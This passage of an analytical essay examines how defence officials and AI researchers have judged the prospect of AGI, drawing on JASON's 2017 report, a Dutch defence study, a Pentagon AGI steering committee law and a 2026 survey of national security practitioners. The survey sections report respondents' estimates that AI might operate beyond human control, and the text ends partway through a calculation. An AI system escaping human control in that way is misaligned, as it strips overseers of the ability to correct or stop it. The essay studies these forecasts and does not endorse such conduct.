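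Much of this accurately described AI in January 2017. The weak step was judging progress towards AGI by the progress of researchers who said they were working on AGI. The general-purpose systems of the 2020s grew mainly out of neural networks, which JASON had counted as progress in ordinary AI. JASON came close to seeing the problem when it observed that successes in AI keep shifting the boundary between existing AI and "hoped-for AGI". Its advice was less final than its reputation suggests. It said that AGI was not *currently* advancing rapidly, that it would obviously matter to defence if it did advance, and that the department should keep watch.

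In this episode the dismissal came from scientists, which fits badly with the story of open-minded scientists and dismissive officials. JASON's briefings were all unclassified and came largely from academics, so a Pentagon official who set AGI aside after reading the report was following expert advice. The most absolute denial in Motherboard's article also came from someone close to the field. Andrew Owen Martin, a technical analyst and the secretary of a British society for the study of AI, told Motherboard that AGI was "not even possible" and compared it to digging a tunnel to the moon.

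Press coverage made JASON sound more certain than it was. Motherboard and ITPro ran headlines saying that scientists had ruled AI out as a threat to humanity. The article by the Federation of American Scientists added, in its own words, not JASON's, that sentient machines "may be permanently in the realm of fiction". A reader could easily mistake that line for the Pentagon's opinion. The Pentagon told Motherboard only that it reads JASON's recommendations and considers them carefully.

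### Three levels of AI and four layers of defence

De Spiegeleire and colleagues gave the opposite advice in 2017, in a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies that the Dutch defence ministry helped to fund. Their forecast was similar to the White House's. They took their dates from Müller and Bostrom and pointed out that 2022 (a 10% chance) and 2040 (an even chance) fell within the horizon of long-term defence planning. The dates also fell within the expected life of some of the expensive equipment that armed forces were buying. A warship that enters service in 2020 and lasts thirty years will still be in use ten years after the even-chance date.

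De Spiegeleire and colleagues put little trust in these dates. They cite a review of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions could not be told apart from those of non-experts. They therefore considered two possible futures. In one, the boom of the 2010s would end in another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest fall, as had happened twice before. In the other, AI was approaching a tipping point that would lead to an explosion of machine intelligence. They listed events that could delay or hasten that explosion, such as discoveries becoming harder to make, or a vivid demonstration setting off a race between states, as the Sputnik satellite did in 1957.

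They favoured the tipping point because AI had richer and more varied funders than in earlier booms, companies were publishing their algorithms, data was plentiful and the results were visible in everyday life. These are good reasons to expect continued progress but weaker reasons to expect general intelligence, since an industry could grow rich on narrow systems alone.

The study centres on a grid whose columns are narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. The rows are four layers of defence, each wider than the last: the armed forces; the ministry and support bodies behind them; all parts of government that deal with security; and a "defence and security ecosystem" that also includes companies and citizens. Ten of the twelve cells contain advice for a small or medium-sized country such as the Netherlands, and the other two are empty.

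| Layer of defence | Narrow AI | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Watch the leaders and buy when it suits | Check whether the current force structure would hold up | – |
| Ministry of defence | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term ones | – |
| Whole of government | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term ones | Start a dialogue with everyone affected |
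| Wider ecosystem | Explore new niches | Explore new niches | Rethink defence fundamentally |

De Spiegeleire and colleagues found that most writing on AI and defence belonged in the top-left cell, which covered narrow AI that would help existing forces do their existing jobs better. The major military powers, above all the United States, were concentrating their efforts there too. The researchers advised smaller countries to let their bigger allies pay for that cell and to move their own attention down and to the right. Finally, they recommended starting to think about superintelligence and talking to the people who already were. They even wondered whether defence organisations might join forces "behind the flag of homo sapiens" to work on controlling it.

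The study attributes the narrow focus to a picture of armed force inherited from the industrial age, in which uniformed soldiers use steel, engines and firepower to defeat an enemy. People who think of defence this way will ask what AI can do for a tank or a jet fighter. Experts on health, education and finance, by contrast, generally expected AI to change the nature of their fields. The study also hints that vested interests play a part. It urges defence organisations to give new options a fair chance against costly existing programmes, because the new options may lack the powerful backers that those programmes have.

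The study's conclusion and its chapters on the future of AI do not claim that scientists were more open than policymakers, nor do they mention cognitive biases. Anyone who cites the study for either point is adding an interpretation. A prevailing picture of war may well distort people's judgement, but members learn it from their organisation, and the study did not test how individuals reason.

The crowded top-left cell is also weaker evidence of disbelief than it seems. All working AI in 2017 was narrow, so people writing about military uses of AI would mostly have written about narrow AI, whatever they expected to come later. De Spiegeleire and colleagues could read only public documents, so any secret contingency plan a ministry had for AGI would not appear in their grid.

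The study gives some evidence about governments outside North America. The Dutch ministry helped pay for it, and De Spiegeleire and colleagues recommended that the ministry think about superintelligence. The views in the study are their own, so it does not show that the ministry believed in superintelligence. They also praised the ministry for emphasising AI in its research agenda for 2016 to 2020. In South Korea, the government announced plans to invest 1 trillion won (about $840 million) in the country's AI industry by 2020, soon after AlphaGo defeated the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. This was an industrial policy and is not evidence of the government's views on AGI.

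### Official warnings before and after ChatGPT

Governments began to mention AGI as a policy matter before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. Nearly all of the report concerned existing or near-term AI, but the commission also advised the government to monitor progress towards more general AI and make sure such systems stayed in line with human goals and values.

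The British government was more explicit, saying in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals differ from those of people. The strategy was mostly about economic growth and discussed this risk only briefly. Still, it suggests that at least one government took the possibility of AGI seriously before ChatGPT was released.

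Official attention was easier to see after ChatGPT, and MIRI lists several examples. Members of the US Senate held a bipartisan forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, acknowledged that many researchers were calling AI an existential threat to humanity. In a report commissioned by the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI warned about loss of control. MIRI campaigns on this danger and has an interest in showing that important people share its concern. Its examples are real, but they show only that officials listened to warnings, not that they agreed with them.

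The State Department, like the Pentagon before JASON's report, had paid outsiders for advice about advanced AI, but this time the outsiders gave a different answer. Part of the apparent change in officials' views may therefore be a change in what their advisers told them, or in which advisers they chose.

Some official bodies began to treat AGI as something to acquire before a rival does. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners evidently took AGI seriously as a possible and valuable technology, but they could have made this recommendation without having thought much about whether anyone could control the result.

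*AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including one in which someone develops AGI or superintelligence within five years. The report says that it does not necessarily reflect the views of every participant or their organisations, so it can't be read as Canadian policy.

Policy organisations outside government moved in the same direction. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published a report on AGI from its Global Risk Program, which also covers nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid collisions. Nine years earlier, it had suggested that sentient machines might always remain fiction. The contrast shows how far the range of respectable topics in Washington had widened, though it was not a straightforward reversal, because sentience is different from general intelligence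 and the organisation's staff may not all hold the same views.

### A Pentagon committee on AGI

The strongest evidence of official attention is an American law. A bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025 would have required the secretary of defense to establish an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress then included a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. The committee's duties still cover AGI.

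DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes those duties. The committee must write policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must study technologies that might lead to such systems, among them the most advanced current models, AI agents and computer hardware that imitates the brain. It must assess how rival countries are pursuing AGI and how the United States could defend itself against what they build. It must also consider how advanced AI would affect commanders, including whether people could still override it.

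In 2017, JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its investment in AGI small because the field was not moving fast. Congress has since required senior Pentagon officials to examine AGI themselves through a new steering committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and several under secretaries. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, the provision became law on 18 December 2025. It told the Pentagon to create the committee by 1 April 2026 and requires quarterly meetings and a report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

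The law is good evidence of only some of the five attitudes that people call taking advanced AI seriously. It shows that Congress thought AGI worth preparing for and was willing to say so publicly, but it gives no probability or date. It also does not show that most members of Congress had thought about AGI, because they voted on a huge bill that Congress passes every year. A few interested legislators can get a clause into such a bill if nobody objects strongly enough to remove it. In a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up the military's use of AI.

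Senior officials can also treat such a committee as just another routine meeting. At least one senator seems to have worried about the committee's priorities. In March 2026, a month before the deadline for creating it, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to stress its importance for competition with China. His letter appears in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

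Some legislators wanted more than a committee. An amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer use a dedicated "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to prepare the department for AGI "and other forms of highly advanced artificial intelligence". A proposed amendment is evidence of what its sponsor wants, but much weaker evidence of what the House or the Pentagon thinks.

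### Officials who called imminent AGI overblown

While Congress was considering the steering committee, two of the White House's main advisers on AI publicly played down AGI. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mixed reception, David Sacks, who led the administration's work on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong. He argued that if the leading model had begun to improve itself, it should have pulled ahead of the others, and no company's model was doing so. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

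Sacks and Krishnan were rejecting a particular date and scenario for AGI, and may still have thought AGI possible and important. Their evidence, one product launch and a few months of close competition between companies, was also too thin to show much about the following ten years. But both understood the technology, having followed AI companies closely as venture capitalists before they joined the government. They also had a political reason to play AGI down, because fear of it strengthened the case for regulations that the administration opposed.

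Four months later, the president they advised signed the act that created the steering committee. The US government therefore had no single view in 2025 of how seriously to take AGI. Some members of Congress wanted the Pentagon to plan for it, while some White House officials were telling the public that it was not coming soon.

### Legislators and local officials

Most politicians are not specialists in AI or defence, and the evidence suggests that many knew little about AI. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers across the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Many respondents said they felt poorly informed about AI and unprepared to make decisions about it. They expected it to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with benefits such as innovation. A majority supported government oversight. Republicans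 were less keen in 2022, but most supported it in 2023.

These officials' views can't be assumed to match those of diplomats or generals, since local government rarely has to plan for foreign powers with advanced AI. The survey is also mostly about AI in general, so it does not establish what they thought of AGI. The officials were willing to take AI seriously but admitted that they did not understand it well. Their main worries resemble those of AI researchers, who also worry more about false information than about extinction.

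*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by the British campaign group ControlAI, describes meetings with more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures. Most of them knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. ControlAI thought lack of time was a large part of the reason, since legislators have few staff and many subjects to cover. Some of those it briefed later publicly supported its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

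ControlAI has an interest in reporting that legislators are uninformed but easy to persuade, because that would make its briefings worth doing and worth funding. Legislators who agreed to a meeting were probably more curious than those who declined. Politicians are also polite to visitors, and may nod and promise to look into a claim they think is nonsense. ControlAI had no comparison group, so its account cannot show how much the briefings changed anyone's mind.

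ControlAI's account still helps to distinguish legislators who have never heard the argument for AGI from those who have heard it and think it absurd. Neither group will mention it in a speech, but they should respond differently when someone explains it to them. Those new to the argument will often ask questions, and some will be persuaded, while those who had already rejected it will mostly repeat their objections. ControlAI describes something closer to the first response. If its description is even roughly right, many British legislators had been silent about advanced AI because nobody had raised it with them.

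Unfamiliarity with the arguments about AGI explains less about defence officials. The Pentagon had commissioned a report on AGI by 2016, and the Dutch defence ministry had helped to fund one by 2017. Officials who read these reports had encountered the arguments, though the scientists advised the Pentagon to spend little on AGI. Finding out what such officials privately believe requires asking them in confidence, as the Institute for Security and Technology did in its survey of national security practitioners.

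## The 2026 survey of national security practitioners and the comparison with researchers

In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology published a confidential survey of national security practitioners. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that the median respondent expected AGI in 2032, ten years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in AI Impacts' latest survey. This appears to reverse the complaint of the 2010s, although the two groups answered different questions about a year and a half apart, and the practitioners were not typical officials.

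### Who took part

The team sent 350 invitations, mostly through its professional networks and partly on participants' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people (32%) completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview and the rest online. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and the team offered $150 for completing it. Respondents who had worked in the US government had a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47% had worked for the Defense Department, 36% for the State Department and 33% for the Executive Office of the President, and many had worked for more than one. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

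National security practitioners and policymakers seldom answer surveys. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, as saying that her institute had found this group very difficult to reach.

### Dates for AGI and superintelligence

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about "AGI-like" and "ASI-like" systems. They defined an AGI-like system as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains", and an ASI-like system as one that significantly surpasses human knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Intelligence includes expertise in particular fields and the ability to reason, adapt to new situations and solve complex problems. The systems could have any degree of autonomy. The definitions don't specify which humans set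 the standard, what the system may cost or whether anyone can buy it.

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI-like systems. The median answer for 50% was 2032, with 63% of respondents giving 2032 or earlier and 80% giving 2035 or earlier. These percentages are shares of respondents, not the probability of AGI by those years. The median answer for 90% was 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

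Seventeen respondents, about 15% of the total, gave years in an impossible order, for example a 10% chance by 2035 but a 50% chance by 2030. The team discarded their 10% and 90% dates and kept their 50% dates. These remaining forecasts deserve little trust, because someone who misunderstood the question may not have meant the 50% date either.

The median date for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, and 81% expected it within ten years of AGI. Twenty respondents said it would never happen. If the team left them out when calculating the median, the median for the whole group would be later.

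### Control and catastrophe

Respondents disagreed much more about whether people could control such systems. They split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would appear before an AGI-like system did, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends, so the median describes the typical respondent poorly.

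The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result when publicizing it. It wrote in its press release that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, which confuses a probability with a share of people. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but someone who gives it a 33% chance thinks it probably won't.

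The press release also describes the event as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". This is much worse than a system that escapes from a test and operates freely until engineers shut it down. Respondents who had the milder event in mind would have given higher probabilities.

The typical respondent seems to have thought that AI could escape human control without killing millions of people. The team defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Only 40% of respondents gave this at least a 5% chance, and 26% gave it at least a 10% chance. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%. If someone gives loss of control a 33% chance and catastrophe a 5% chance, and thinks catastrophe could come only through loss of control, they expect about 15% of losses of control to end in catastrophe (0.05 / 0.33).

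The most widely publicised result is that 61% of respondents thought the risk of catastrophe was at or above the level society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. This figure covers only the 56 people, about half the sample, who gave definite answers about both the level of risk and the level they found acceptable. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than the one they found acceptable, and 9 put both in the same range. A person in the second group might estimate the risk at 2% and accept 4%, so only the first 25 clearly thought the risk was too high. They make up less than a quarter of all 111 respondents.

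Although respondents expected AGI soon, only 10% said developers should prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed.

### What respondents said about their colleagues

The team also asked respondents to name the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report "near-universal agreement" that the sector underestimates the pace of AI progress and is slow to adapt. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Another wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI." Several described colleagues who were only starting conversations that specialists had been having for years.

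These answers are probably the survey's best evidence for the old complaint, because they describe officials who did not take part. But the question was worded as though a gap existed, and specialists in pandemics or cyber security might well say their colleagues neglect those subjects too. "Near-universal" is also a judgement rather than a count. The team used language models to help find themes in the answers, then read the full text to check and refine the results.

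Some respondents thought the community made the opposite mistake. One wrote that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to integrate into military equipment. Both criticisms could be right, because an official might trust a chatbot too much today and still be unprepared for the AI that replaces it in five years.

Many respondents blamed a lack of technical expertise. They said the government depends on AI companies for information about the companies' own products and cannot test the claims independently. Others worried less about a sudden disaster than about people handing over so much work to AI that they lose the skills to take it back. In a separate question, 39% ranked the gradual ceding of human agency to AI among the three greatest AI threats to national security, compared with 72% for deliberate misuse by adversaries.

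A few respondents rejected AGI as a guide to policy, and some of them accused companies of changing its definition to attract investment. They may still have expected advanced AI fairly soon. Someone can think governments should prepare for particular capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, without caring whether a system with them counts as AGI.

### How much the survey can show

The foreword says the sample size was designed to ensure that respondents were "not overly biased in either direction". A large sample reduces random error, but it cannot correct for inviting an unusual group. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe theirs as a convenience sample and warn that it probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue.

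The respondents' backgrounds support that warning. Over 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. More than half listed technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. About 13% had never served in the US government. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey cannot show what British or Chinese officials think.

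Suppose, for example, that a tenth of all national security officials work on AI policy, and that 65% of that tenth expect AGI by 2032, compared with 25% of other officials. In a sample where 93% work on AI policy, about 62% would expect AGI by 2032 (0.93 × 65 + 0.07 × 25). In the whole profession, only 29% would (0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 25). These inputs are invented, but they show that the survey's 63% is compatible with most officials expecting AGI much later or never having thought about it.

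Another reason for caution is that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the survey and was a partner in the wider project. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its head of AI and national security called the survey a "wake up call for policymakers". A sponsor with a cause can influence which questions a survey includes and which results get publicity. But the survey team is solely responsible for the analysis, and it published awkward details such as the inconsistent forecasts and the objections to the idea of AGI, so the figures deserve more trust than the headlines about them.

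### The dates side by side

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that their respondents' timelines are close to those of the "professional forecasting community". One of their two sources for this is a question about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast events. On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for that question was August 2028, about four years earlier than the practitioners' median. The forecast for a harder standard, the "first general AI system", was October 2032, which is much closer to the practitioners' median.

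The claim also leaves out forecasters who gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose staff co-wrote the practitioner survey, ran its own panel during some of the same weeks, and the superforecasters on that panel gave 2047. The table compares these groups with the AI authors surveyed by AI Impacts (results from Portfolio) and the researchers polled by Cybernews (as reported by Playtech).

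| Group | Sample | When | What must exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners | 111, recruited through contacts | April–July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| AI authors | 1,580 analysed, from six publication venues | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| AI authors, other question | Respondents in the same survey | December 2024 | Machines that could carry out every occupation | 2098 |
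| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Standing panel of over 300 | April–May 2026 | Affordable commercial AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | About 60 on the same panel | April–May 2026 | As for the experts | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | About 1,800 volunteers | July 2026 | One system that passes several tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
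| Metaculus, "general" | About 1,900 volunteers | July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers polled by Cybernews | 103 | October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2028–2031 |

The surveys use different statistics for their central dates. The practitioners' date is the median of their individual answers, while AI Impacts' dates come from averaged probability curves. The Cybernews date is a range because respondents chose between periods instead of naming a year.

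### Why practitioners' dates are earlier

The difference in definitions is clearest between the practitioners' survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts. The two surveys overlapped, so their timing explains little of the gap between 2032 and 2050. But the Institute's definition was much stricter. It required a machine to beat top professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in their occupations, to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Most panellists also had to agree that such a machine existed.

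Suppose that in 2032 a laboratory builds a system that reasons as well as an ordinary graduate in every field but costs twenty times as much as a graduate to run. That could count as AGI in the practitioner survey. It would not count for the panel until it was much better and cheaper, was on sale and had convinced most of the experts. Someone who expected these steps to take 13 years would use the same forecast to answer 2032 in the practitioner survey and 2045 in the panel survey.

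The AI Impacts definition is also stricter, because it requires machines to beat workers at every task, including physical ones, and to do so more cheaply. A machine could have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains and still be unable to fix a pipe. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the AI authors' date by much more than ten years, so a difference in wording could easily explain the gap between them and the practitioners, although nobody has tested how much of the gap it explains.

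Timing probably also explains part of the ten-year gap. AI authors answered in December 2024, about 18 months before most practitioners. Their forecast had moved earlier by five years in the 14 months since the previous round, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates to October 2023. At that rate, it would have reached about 2036 by mid-2026, closing more than half the gap. This is a rough guess, since the forecast has never moved steadily.

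Events in 2026 gave forecasters good reason to revise their dates. The practitioner survey opened soon after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, and several respondents said their forecasts had moved earlier in recent months. The Forecasting Research Institute saw a similar change while its survey was open. Less than three weeks after that survey opened, METR added a result for a preview of Mythos that roughly doubled the length of software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, to 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to what the median expert expected by the end of the year.

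The third explanation is selection. Almost all the practitioners had worked on AI policy, but few of the researchers had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Some AI policy work, such as procurement, doesn't require thinking about AGI. But the comparison is still between officials who specialise in AI policy and researchers who mostly don't specialise in AI's long-term future.

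A fairer comparison would use researchers who also think about advanced AI for a living. Many of them work at the leading AI companies, which AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents. Interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that these researchers would give earlier dates.

The Cybernews poll allows a rough comparison with the practitioner survey because the definitions and dates are closer. In the poll, 66% of respondents thought that AGI already existed or would within five years, that is, by October 2031, while 63% of practitioners gave 2032 or earlier. The poll is too weak to show that the two groups agree, but it gives no sign that practitioners expect AGI sooner than researchers do. If anything, the researchers' dates are slightly earlier.

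### What is left of the reversal

Given these explanations, there is no good evidence that national security officials in general expect AGI earlier than AI researchers do, but the explanations don't show that officials expect it later either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation that has long worked on AI risk, looks at five kinds of expert and finds none of their forecasts especially reliable. A comparison between two such groups is even less reliable.

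The survey shows that many experienced people in American national security take AGI seriously. About 70 respondents expected it by 2032. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have disagreed, that is a fifth of the 350 people invited. It is therefore false that all defence and foreign-policy people in 2026 dismissed AGI as science fiction.

The practitioners gave earlier dates than AI authors but seem to have been less worried about the worst outcomes. Among the AI authors surveyed in 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio. In the Cybernews poll, more than 40% gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Only 26% of practitioners gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, and most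 put the chance of extinction below 1%.

That comparison has the same problems as the comparison of dates. The events differ, and "this century" allows fifty more years than "by 2050". The practitioners also chose from ranges that included several low probabilities, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Still, anyone who uses the early dates to argue that officials now take AI more seriously than scientists would need to explain why the risk estimates suggest the opposite.

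Security specialists may worry more than scientists, though, about AI increasing the risk of biological weapons. Mauro quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised by how widely respondents agreed that it does. She had found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. But only 25 people answered those questions, and she was comparing their answers with what she had heard in her own conversations. She also said 70% thought AI already increased the risk, but only 33% thought so, and another 37% expected it to within three years.

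People who expect AGI to arrive late may still think AI is important. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts dated AGI to 2050, but on average they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. An official who shared that view would have plenty to prepare for, even if they didn't expect AGI during their career.

### A survey that could measure the gap

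A proper comparison would put the same questions to random samples of officials and researchers in the same month. The officials should be drawn from staff lists, not from the contacts of an organisation that works on AI. They should include people who deal with ships, budgets or trade agreements as well as those who deal with AI. The researchers should include people at company laboratories as well as those who publish at conferences. The organisers should report results separately for people who belong to both groups.

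The invitation shouldn't mention AGI, because people who find the idea exciting might respond at a different rate from people who find it silly. Organisers could then randomly select some of the people who didn't reply and follow up with phone calls or larger payments. If the people who then responded gave much later dates for AGI than the first respondents, the organisers would know that enthusiasts had distorted the first results.

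Each respondent should see a description of a machine without the label "AGI". Half of the officials and half of the researchers could get a looser description, such as human-level knowledge and reasoning in all fields, and the rest a stricter one, such as outperforming top professionals at an affordable cost. Suppose officials gave median dates of 2034 for the looser description and 2049 for the stricter one, and researchers gave 2036 and 2051. The two groups would then differ by only two years on each description, while the stricter wording would move both groups' dates back by fifteen years. No existing survey makes it possible to separate these two effects in this way.

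Dates alone would cover only part of what people mean by taking AI seriously, so the questionnaire should cover all five attitudes:

- Could anyone ever build this machine?
- How likely is it to exist by 2035, and by 2050?
- By what year is there an even chance that it will exist, if ever?
- Should your government spend money on preparing for it this year, and how much of the possible harm could early preparation prevent?
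- Have you raised the subject in a meeting or a signed document in the past year, and would you do so if you thought it relevant?

Comparing the last answer with the others would show whether some officials are like the imaginary Hale, who wants contingency plans but never mentions AGI outside her ministry. Results from the practitioner survey suggest that such people may exist. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that its respondents strongly supported mandatory regulation in a confidential survey, but that this has not led to broad public calls for it. That support came mainly from the 42 people who answered the optional cyber security questions.

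Some officials may be guarded even in a confidential survey. A list experiment can help check this. Half the officials see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "My department should take the possibility of this machine seriously". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the extra statement, although nobody has revealed which statements they agree with. If only 25% agree when asked directly, the other 15% may be hiding their views. The method needs large samples because each person's answer carries little information.

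Even for the direct questions, the survey would have to be much larger than the 2026 survey. It would need about 390 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between them. That would take about 1,200 invitations to officials at the practitioner survey's response rate, and about 3,900 to researchers at AI Impacts' latest rate. The figure for officials is likely to be too low, because those who don't work on AI would probably reply less often than those who do.

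The biggest obstacle is access. Intelligence agencies will not hand over staff lists, and a defence ministry might not want the public to know what its staff think. But AI Impacts could solve part of the problem cheaply by giving a random subset of its next sample the practitioners' definition of AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute could do the same with its panel. This would show how much of the gap in the published dates disappears when everyone answers the same question, though not what ordinary officials believe.

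## Cognitive biases and rival explanations

People who think officials neglect advanced AI often blame cognitive biases. The classic account is *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute now called MIRI, reviewed psychology experiments on judgement and considered how each error would affect people thinking about catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. He conceded that there was not yet a body of experiments on how people think about human extinction. Applying these biases to AI therefore means extrapolating from experiments about floods, insurance and causes of death, many of them run on students.

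### Biases that favour dismissal

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Two psychologists later counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. Memory can also limit how large a disaster people expect. Robert Kates, who studied flood plains in the 1960s, suggested that people living there expected no flood to be worse than the recent ones. Nobody remembers the arrival of a machine with general intelligence, so an official who relies on memory will probably underestimate its chances, and may assume that AI can do nothing worse than existing systems have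 done.

But a lack of precedent is also evidence. By 2016, AI researchers had been trying to build general intelligence for sixty years without success, which was a fair reason to doubt that they would succeed in 2017. The availability heuristic misleads people only when they give their inability to recall an example more weight than that record justifies.

Normalcy bias is the tendency to treat signs of danger as part of ordinary life. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room where people were sitting. When people were alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When one person sat with two of the experimenters' helpers, who deliberately ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. People who are unsure what smoke means see that others are calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. An official whose colleagues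 treat each new AI system as another office tool may draw the same conclusion about AI.

Status quo bias is a preference for the existing arrangement. In a 1991 study, Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo offered Californian electricity customers several combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to a reliable supply, 60% preferred to keep it and 6% chose a cheaper, less reliable one. Among those used to an unreliable supply, 58% preferred to keep it and only 6% chose to pay more for the better one. A defence ministry with the same preference would keep buying warships but demand a special justification for planning for AGI. This bias affects what officials do more than what they expect, since an official can predict AGI by 2035 and still prefer to leave the budget unchanged.

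Some people reject a claim just because it sounds absurd. A claim sounds absurd to them when it bears little resemblance to what they already know, so new technologies can seem as absurd as nonsense. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who later built the first nuclear reactor, replied "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could be used to build nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky explains that Fermi thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating.

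Experiments show that people can be wrong even when they feel almost certain. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong one time in ten. An official who is certain that AGI is impossible might be right, but the certainty is poor evidence. Stories like Fermi's can also mislead, because people retell the ideas that seemed absurd and came true, and forget the many that didn't.

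People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 in four years and asked what it would be five years later. At the same growth rate, it would have reached about 22,000. About two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of that.

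METR's measurements show how much this error could matter for AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November. Suppose someone used only these two figures to predict the horizon of a model released 73 days later, on 5 February 2026:

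- **Straight line:** The horizon rose by 260 minutes in 273 days, or 0.95 minutes a day. Another 73 days adds 70 minutes, which gives about 390.
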